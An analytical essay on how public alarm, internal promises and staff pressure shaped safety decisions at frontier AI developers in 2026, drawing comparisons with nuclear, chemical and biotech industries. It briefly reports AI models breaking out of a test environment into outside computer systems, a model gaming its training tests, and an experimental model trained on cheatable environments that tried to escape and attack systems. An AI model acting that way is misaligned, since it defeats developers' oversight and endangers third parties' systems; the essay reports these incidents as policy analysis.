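Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to apply a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) if tests suggest that a new model could help a person with modest skills make a biological weapon. These safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. In the original version of the policy, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. If a model reaches "Critical", the top tier of OpenAI's Preparedness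 Framework, OpenAI must pause development while it works out further protections.

A promise of this kind has an advantage over a decision made at launch, because the company writes it before anyone knows how much a delay will cost, and staff can point to it when managers are impatient to release a product. Anthropic (2026) calls this an "internal forcing function" and says that the need to comply led it to build better classifiers. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that governments later drew on the idea. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic did not list calming the public among its aims, but a company would be unlikely to state that aim even if it had it.

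The threshold is the weak point, because the company that decides whether a model has crossed it will also bear the cost if it has. Anthropic found that its models soon passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic says that it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases.

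### Promises kept and missed

Anthropic's record under its own policy is mixed, though its first lapses were small. In October 2024, it admitted in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

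In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, the most demanding step that any version of its safety policy had yet required. That same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer included stopping skilled employees who might steal the model.

A bigger failure came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's risk report, that the blocking classifiers had not run on these contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are presumably a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, which limits the danger. But when Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ASL-3 had proved feasible, the classifiers had not been running on these chats for nine months. The company evidently did not know, or did not say, that one of its main safeguards was partly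 switched off.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has also found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was "very low". It counts in Anthropic's favour that it gave METR non-public material when it did not yet have to submit to any outside review. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response.

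### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, the day after Pew finished the survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old requirements into those the company will meet whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, compare the versions in detail.

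| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release a model without safeguards that kept risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |
| Security against theft by foreign governments | Required at a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
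| Models that can do AI research | Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened it. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct readers who took the policy as binding.

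Anthropic's main argument for the change is that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would lead the field and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

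Another argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was negative, came to think that Anthropic was right to drop a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also value the new reports, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

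Critics see the change as a broken commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes outsiders who now think that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Every company can also make the argument about rivals. If each developer considers only the danger its model adds to what competitors have already released, all of them can proceed while the total danger keeps rising. Version 3.0 partly guards against this by requiring Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any risk report that relies on such a comparison.

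Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. One revision made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and another let the trust ask for outside review. These are modest improvements, but being free to pause does not oblige the company to do so. Public alarm did not prevent the loosening, which came when about two in three Americans wanted the technology to advance more slowly.

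### The restricted release of Mythos

Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that its best model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It held the model back from general release but gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers got anything similar.

The new policy did not require this. Hacking was never one of the formal risk categories that triggered safeguards, and version 3.0 had removed the old policy's references to it. The public could not have demanded restraint either, because it had never heard of the model. The most likely causes are Anthropic's own tests and the prospect of blame if criminals had used Mythos in its first weeks.

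Some people thought Anthropic's warnings also served as advertising. Altman called them "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Nolan points out that few companies have so consistently warned that their own consumer product might destroy civilisation, and that fear is effective marketing. But Anthropic probably did not invent the danger. It said that Mythos had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Nolan allows that the fear might be justified in this case. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme. A week after the announcement, OpenAI released its own security model only to vetted customers, perhaps because it shared the worry or had noticed how much attention a restricted model gets.

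The restriction was short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Ending a precaution this way is reasonable if the safeguards work.

In this case the developer alarmed the government about its own work, as molecular biologists had done in 1974 about their own experiments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits the Mythos announcement with turning the Trump administration into a gatekeeper for new models. By late July the government had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and the related, more powerful Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says this process has few rules and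 little transparency. The delays reduced whatever risk the models posed, but they reflected the government's caution, not the companies'. Developers also learned that they can lose control over their own products by announcing a danger, and TEPCO's managers had kept quiet for fear of much the same thing.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

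The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' computer systems, and several other developers soon reported incidents of their own. The timing suggests that the disclosure prompted some of the signatures. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. It did so on 4 June, when it revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

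Signing the statement required little sacrifice from the companies, so by that test it was not internal caution. The statement included no request for any of them to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so signing was not a revolt against management either.

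It would be unfair to call the appeal a show, because the signers were asking to give outsiders power over their own work, which companies rarely do. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for not acting alone. Chemical companies faced the same free-riding problem after Bhopal. Anthropic had concluded in June that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several leading laboratories in several countries, according to a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. The government was unreceptive. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later, "because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, the companies had asked for something they were unlikely to get, and they could keep working at full speed in the meantime.

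### OpenAI pauses some of its work

OpenAI soon slowed down on its own. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests of a coming model, Astra, had shown large advances in coding and hacking, and that the company could no longer rule out the Critical threshold. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, according to Fortune (2026), it said it had paused training for two weeks and would use AI models more to monitor other models during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

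The pause had several possible causes, but the one best supported by the evidence is the combination of OpenAI's own tests and its written promise. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day, and its framework set out what to do next. Without the framework, managers would have had to invent a response in the middle of a race. OpenAI could have claimed that the evidence was too uncertain, but to its credit, it treated its inability to rule out the threshold as enough reason to pause.

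The July incident probably mattered as well. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to it, though the incident had underscored the urgency. In July, Altman had said more openly that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and was the first he had felt "viscerally". Some outside experts thought the model involved might already have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July, although it had shut that model down and restricted access to it. The company therefore chose when to declare that the threshold had been crossed, and its declaration concerned a different model.

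Staff were another source of pressure. OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics, and two other people who had led safety or alignment work there had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, as saying that even more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. That is plausible, because people who can build frontier models are scarce and can easily find work with a rival. But it is one outsider's opinion, and people leave companies for many reasons.

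The government had less to do with the pause. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). After the restrictions on GPT-5.6, the company could also expect officials to delay a dangerous model anyway. If so, OpenAI gave up less by pausing first than it seemed to.

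OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A planned offering gives a company a reason to avoid scandal and look responsible, but it also makes a product delay more damaging. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which consideration mattered more there.

The pause covered only some of OpenAI's work and interrupted training for two weeks, and the company soon released the model as GPT-6 Astra. But the pause led to a restriction that outlasted it. In an update before the release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking capabilities at first. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. The rewrite may correct an outdated policy or remove an inconvenient one, and readers will have to compare the two versions to judge which.

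### Anthropic's case against pausing

Anthropic faced the same public and bad news that summer but reached a different conclusion. On 14 August it published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It also revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release.

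This argument depends on the safeguards working, but the same document disclosed the eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats. Anthropic did not have to reveal so much, though, and a company that only wanted to look safe would have revealed less. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but would not have expected Anthropic to admit to all of them.

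Two weeks later Anthropic gave a fuller defence in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which shows that the company had stopped a good deal of work, much of it before the incidents became public.

| When | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Threw away three days of Mythos training after signs that the model was gaming its tests |
| April | Froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of them |
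| From early April | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features |
| After the July incidents | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training for several weeks |

A training environment is a set of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. If the model can earn rewards by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test system and attack other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The month-long freeze therefore addressed a cause of dangerous behaviour, and it delayed work.

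The steps from February to April are the strongest evidence of internal caution at any frontier developer in 2026. Anthropic diverted engineers and time when no outsider was asking it to, and it set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Public alarm can't have caused this, except in the loose sense that a company has more to lose from an accident when the public is frightened. However, the evidence comes only from Anthropic, which published the list when critics were comparing it unfavourably with OpenAI. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

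The two companies were therefore closer than they looked. OpenAI announced a pause but soon resumed, while Anthropic said it did not need one, although it had already paused several things. Some of their own staff were satisfied with neither response. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe.

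### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that fear being overtaken by their rivals could all agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to sell less of a product or release it later is one of the clearest examples. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

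In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object when an executive speaks in favour of restraint.

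Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. If a broader exemption let a few dominant companies agree to delay products, they might also use it to keep prices high or keep newcomers out.

Antitrust law still allows a company to pause by itself, as OpenAI did. Companies may also jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition, and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did roughly that. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Antitrust law therefore explains the lack of a joint pause better than it explains any company's failure to take its own precautions.

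### Lobbying and loose promises

A company that wants the government to hold everyone to the same rules should support such rules when a legislature proposes them. The record is poor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen were among those who spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and promote light regulation. Brockman's spending was not company policy, but he helped run OpenAI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

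In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Outside audits are the usual remedy for such distrust. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded that it did not have one yet. Opposing compulsory checks in the states while asking Washington for help with slowing down looks like a preference for rules that are a long way off, although a company can have honest objections to a particular audit law.

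The promises companies did sign in late 2026 were easy to keep. On 9 November ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Responsible Care also began with goals that a company could meet by doing almost nothing, but it had yearly reports, which the Paris Call lacks.

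### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

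Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A developer whose models can break into computer systems has good reasons to control information about them, and an employee can care about safety and still break a sensible rule. But outside evaluators need employees to talk frankly, including about results that embarrass the company.

The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who was right. Anyone at OpenAI who deals with an evaluator now knows that a misjudgment could lead to dismissal, so the safest course is to share less information. Two months earlier, fear of losing such people had been one of the more plausible reasons for the company to pause.

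## What the cases have in common and what they predict for frontier AI developers

Many pressures acted on frontier AI developers in 2026, so we can't tell from their conduct alone which ones make a company careful. Older technologies offer more evidence, though its quality varies widely.

| Case | Who was alarmed | Main response | Best evidence | Strength of the claim that alarm caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
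| Coal mines near a disaster | People in the same state | Fewer accidents and slower work, for a time | Comparison with mines elsewhere | Moderate, since managers may have reacted to the disaster itself |
| CT scanners | Patients, doctors and hospitals | Low-dose designs | Patents compared with those for similar devices | Fairly strong |
| Workplaces near a named violator | Probably workers | Fewer hazards and injuries | Comparison of fines just above and below the publicity threshold | Strong for publicity, weaker for workers' pressure |
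| Chemical plants after Bhopal | General public and investors | An industry code | Members compared with other companies | Strong for the code's adoption, weak for safer plants |
| American reactors after Three Mile Island | General public, government and utilities | Peer inspections and retraining | Decades of data on emergency shutdowns | Moderate, because regulation tightened too |
| Japanese reactors before Fukushima | Neighbours and anti-nuclear groups | Silence about a tsunami estimate | TEPCO's admissions and a parliamentary inquiry | Moderate |
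| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then residents of Cambridge | A pause and containment, then lobbying | Letters, hearings and court records | None for the pause, strong for Cambridge's rules |
| Gain-of-function research | Other scientists, then politicians | Stopped projects | Funding records and interviews | Strong for stopping work, absent for safer handling |
| Self-driving cars | General public and local officials | Safeguards at Uber, omissions at Cruise | Accident investigations and crash rates | Moderate for Uber, weak for Waymo |
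| Social media | Parents, politicians and staff | New protections, but restricted research | Internal documents cited in court | Fairly strong |
| AI chatbots | Families and state officials | Age checks and limits for minors | Order of events | Fairly strong for the changes, weak for their benefit |
| Frontier AI | General public, staff and executives | Brief pauses and looser promises | Company statements | Weak |

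Only the studies of mines, scanners and workplaces compare organisations exposed to public alarm with similar ones that were not. All three found real changes in conduct, but the hazards were specific and well understood. For the technologies that most resemble frontier AI, the evidence consists mainly of documents and the order of events. Twelve well-known cases also can't prove a theory with five overlapping conditions, so it is safer to treat the conditions as hypotheses.

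### Five conditions for caution

A developer has more reason to take care when people can see a harm and trace it to the product. The Uber case fits this best, since the company rebuilt its testing programme after investigators traced a death to particular faults in its car and its supervision. Recombinant DNA is the weakest fit, because biologists paused their experiments before the work had hurt anyone. When the developer holds the evidence, traceable harm can also give it a reason to hide that evidence, as when lawyers advised Meta's researchers to leave out findings about teenagers.

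Safety seems to last longer when it is also profitable. American reactors are the best example, because fewer shutdowns meant more electricity to sell. The coal mines fit this pattern least well, because becoming safer reduced their output. But their caution did not last, so profit may matter more for sustaining caution than for starting it.

The third condition is an outsider who can check what the developer does and punish the developer. Waymo fits best, because California could see that the company's first fix for construction zones had failed and could bar its cars from freeways. The accident record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, fits worst, because the code probably prevented some accidents before outsiders inspected any company, and certification later reduced pollution but had no detectable effect on accidents. Outside checks may therefore matter most where safety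 isn't profitable.

Staff who can object also help. The clearest evidence is that publicity about workplace violations improved nearby workplaces only where unions were strong. Meta fits this pattern least well, because its executives overruled employees who objected. The difference may be that a union can penalize an employer for ignoring its members. Meta's researchers could do little more than ask for changes until Frances Haugen took the documents to Congress.

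Finally, developers are likely to be more candid when admitting a risk does not threaten the whole enterprise. The contrast between American utilities, which could admit faults after Three Mile Island, and TEPCO, which was still defending its claim of absolute safety, fits this prediction best. Recombinant DNA again fits worst, because the biologists who called for a pause published their warning even though they risked losing control of their field to Congress.

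The 1974 pause happened without most of these conditions, but the field was small, scientists had little to gain from breaking it secretly, and not much money was at stake yet.

Frontier AI developers meet the five conditions unevenly. Harm to a chatbot's user often leaves a transcript that a court can read, but there is nothing to trace for a catastrophe that has not happened, and companies earn little by preventing one. Outside evaluators depend largely on what the company shows them. Staff have unusual influence because rivals want to hire them, although the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them more reluctant to use that influence.

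### INPO as a model for AI

Some writers want AI companies to create the missing conditions themselves by copying INPO, the institute through which American nuclear utilities inspect one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for this. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

AI companies share a reputation, and their leaders seem to worry about it. In *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, Tangermann relays a report in The Economist that they fear a catastrophe that would turn the public against AI. Trout expects this shared reputation to lead to free riding, the problem that chemical companies faced after Bhopal.

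Trout adds a problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as more companies reach the frontier.

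INPO used more than peer pressure to deal with such problems. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. INPO could also bring in the regulator. Trout cites a case in which INPO got a utility's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

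Trout proposes that the government make the few leading AI developers insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. The insurer would inspect its members, and the legal mandate would shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust suits. Today's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, which Trout thinks has "a very long way to go".

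The timing of INPO's creation is a serious objection. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that utilities set it up only after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island. Trout's own evidence supports this. From 1975, American law made reactor owners share the cost of one another's largest accidents, yet they founded neither INPO nor the mutual insurer until an accident happened. A financial stake in a rival's safety was evidently not enough to make them act. Thomas also notes that private nuclear insurers can together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

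Shared reputation can also lead companies to hide one another's faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Trout presents this as an example of the industry policing itself. The settlement did protect the industry, but it probably also kept useful information from the public.

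*How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* makes a different complaint, that some advocates of nuclear-style licences for future AI models say present models need no regulation, despite the harm they already do. Nuclear engineers assume that any fault, however small, can combine with others to cause a disaster, so regulators control every part of a plant, down to the concrete. A company that dismisses small failures is not using the method that made reactors safer.

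Even INPO has trouble getting every nuclear company to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several startups were reluctant. These companies did not exist during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they may not see the older utilities' reputation as their own. An AI equivalent of INPO would face the same difficulty with each new developer.

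### Self-regulation with a government supervisor

Partly for these reasons, the proposal that has made the most progress would give the industry's own body legal powers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested copying FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would fund the new body and, at first, voluntarily submit their models for testing at least 30 days before release. The tests could later become compulsory.

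*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that FINRA is strict enough to copy. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved it. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply.

Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, accepts that design matters. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* he argues that an industry body under no pressure will write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would therefore let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the answer is inadequate, and he would give independent members a majority on the board. The people who considered an INPO for offshore drilling in 2010 also wanted government involved. According to Claims Journal's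 *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the co-chairman of the White House commission wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation.

The AI companies' arrangements so far are weaker. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later President Trump announced a voluntary White House accord in which AI companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Steinbock's *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal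 oversight to succeed.

The promise of outside audits goes further than Responsible Care did in its first decade. But an auditor can only report a failure, and someone else has to act on it. *Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated this problem in 2023, arguing that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient but might build the expertise and institutions that later laws would need.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

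The 1975 Asilomar meeting appeals to people worried about AI because the biologists acted before any accident had happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the meeting as evidence that risky research can continue under careful controls, citing decades of discoveries with no documented harm to public health. That record is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the controls prevented harm, because it would look the same if the engineered bacteria had never been dangerous.

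AI researchers have already tried to repeat the meeting. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that the biologists stopped work before meeting to decide how to resume, while the institute called for a pause only after publishing its principles. It proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, when companies were already competing to sell AI products.

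*Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Biologists also competed with each other, but most depended on the same few funders. The National Institutes of Health could make the Asilomar agreement a condition of its grants, whereas no single funder has that kind of power over AI companies.

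Blue and Hogan mainly object that the Asilomar model lets the people who expect to profit from a technology decide which of its risks deserve discussion, while everyone else can only react. Many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting about 25 years later, where participants agreed that the model was out of date. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not address the public's other worries. Commercial interests had also weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves, and that problem is much greater in AI, where the leading developers are companies.

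More ethicists and lawyers were invited to later meetings, but a meeting cannot bind people who disagree with its conclusions. In 2015 scientists met to discuss editing human embryos, and three years later He Jiankui edited embryos anyway.

The AI proposals also tend to follow the Asilomar meeting, which produced technical rules, when the citizens' board in Cambridge is the better model. That board won training for technicians and seats for them on safety committees. A similar board could question an AI company about matters its engineers might overlook, though it could hardly govern a technology that people use everywhere.

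### Where the analogies may fail

Frontier AI differs from the older cases in ways that could make them poor guides. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The differences mentioned in those works include AI's speed, the dominance of private companies, the difficulty of checking software and the lack of agreement about the danger. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because people can learn from it why a policy would fail for AI.

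The speed of AI development affects both safety rules and the evidence for them. The NIH took 16 months to turn the Asilomar agreement into full guidelines, and INPO visits each plant about every two years. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy in less than five months of 2026. An inspector who returned to an AI developer after two years would find different models and rules. Researchers may also struggle to learn which precautions work, since the effect of the scanner scandal on safety patents took about four years to become clear.

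International rivalry makes restraint harder. An American AI company that pauses may fall behind a Chinese one, whereas an American utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a Soviet one. An agreement between governments could help, but Hatz describes a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see an American plan to control the pace of AI development the same way.

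Models that anyone can download pose a further difficulty because their developers can't recall them. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter in favour of such models by early August 2026. Peer pressure among a few leading companies would do little to restrain someone who adapts a downloaded model at home.

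AI executives also raise the alarm themselves, which few leaders of the older industries did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. A company that has called its technology a threat to humanity should find it easier than TEPCO did to announce a danger, because it wouldn't be contradicting itself and may even look responsible. Admitting its own carelessness is harder, because that undermines its claim to be the right company to build the technology.

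Alarm from developers can also serve their interests. Matt Stoller argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that the more immediate danger is letting the builders of AI decide how it is governed. He thinks ordinary law, such as negligence and fraud law, could manage the risks if courts applied it to the powerful people building AI. Conley reports in *‘Hit the Brakes’* (2026) that progressive politicians welcomed Amodei's warning but wanted Congress to lead the response. These critics can accept that the danger is real, because a developer can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer rules that suit its business.

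The last and most troubling difference is that the worst AI accident might leave nobody to learn from it, whereas mines, reactors and self-driving cars became safer after accidents that people survived and studied. Thomas argues that irreversible harm calls for tests and limits before release, since a court can only act afterwards. Near misses could partly replace accidents as a source of lessons, as OpenAI's July breakout seems to have done. But companies can learn from them only about dangers that give some warning, and a model that behaved well in every test until it could do serious damage would produce no near misses.

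### Six predictions

In the predictions that follow, high confidence means about an 80% chance of being right, and moderate confidence means about 65%. These percentages are judgments, because the cases are too few and too different to calculate probabilities from.

When a chatbot harms a user and leaves a record that a family or a court can read, the developer will probably address that fault within months. It will act less reliably against catastrophic risks that have not yet hurt anyone. The cases of scanner makers, Uber, and OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit support this prediction. The 1974 pause and Anthropic's month-long freeze of its training environments in 2026 are evidence against it. Confidence in the prediction is high. It would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, two leading developers had each delayed a major model for at least three months, without a government order, because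 of a danger that had hurt nobody.

Where outsiders don't check, developers will keep precautions that also help the business and weaken those that only cost money. Better security should survive because customers want it too, but developers are more likely to shorten long testing periods and release capabilities they had withheld. Chemical companies prevented accidents more readily than they cut pollution, and TEPCO repaired cracks that could stop its reactors but left its battery rooms unprotected. Uber's slow return to testing is the best evidence against this prediction, though its caution lasted only until it gave up its self-driving unit. This prediction also deserves high confidence. It would be wrong if a developer withheld a profitable capability for more than a year while a rival sold the same thing and no law required restraint.

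Developers who expect hostile readers will write at length about the dangers of AI but put less on paper about their own mistakes. TEPCO's silence, the advice of Meta's lawyers and the hidden clones in San Francisco support this prediction, while Anthropic's admission that its filters had been off for months counts against it. If the law required every developer to report, the pattern would probably weaken, because no company would look worse than its rivals just for reporting. OpenAI has asked Congress for such a requirement. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that it would cover the kind of incident OpenAI had just had. Confidence in the prediction is moderate. It would be disproved if a company whose risk report had been used against it in court described its failures just as fully in its next two reports, and its outside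 evaluators confirmed that they had lost no access.

If public attention moves elsewhere for two years, voluntary promises will weaken unless a law, a contract or a permanent outside body protects them. Drug companies and coal mines became less careful over time, Cambridge let its first safeguards lapse by accident, and Meta dropped its fact-checkers when the political pressure changed. INPO and the low-dose scanners lasted, but both had commercial advantages. Confidence in this prediction is only moderate because Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while alarm was still high, so fading attention is not the only cause. The prediction would be wrong if coverage and concern fell sharply and most leading developers kept the same thresholds, testing times and safety staffing two years later.

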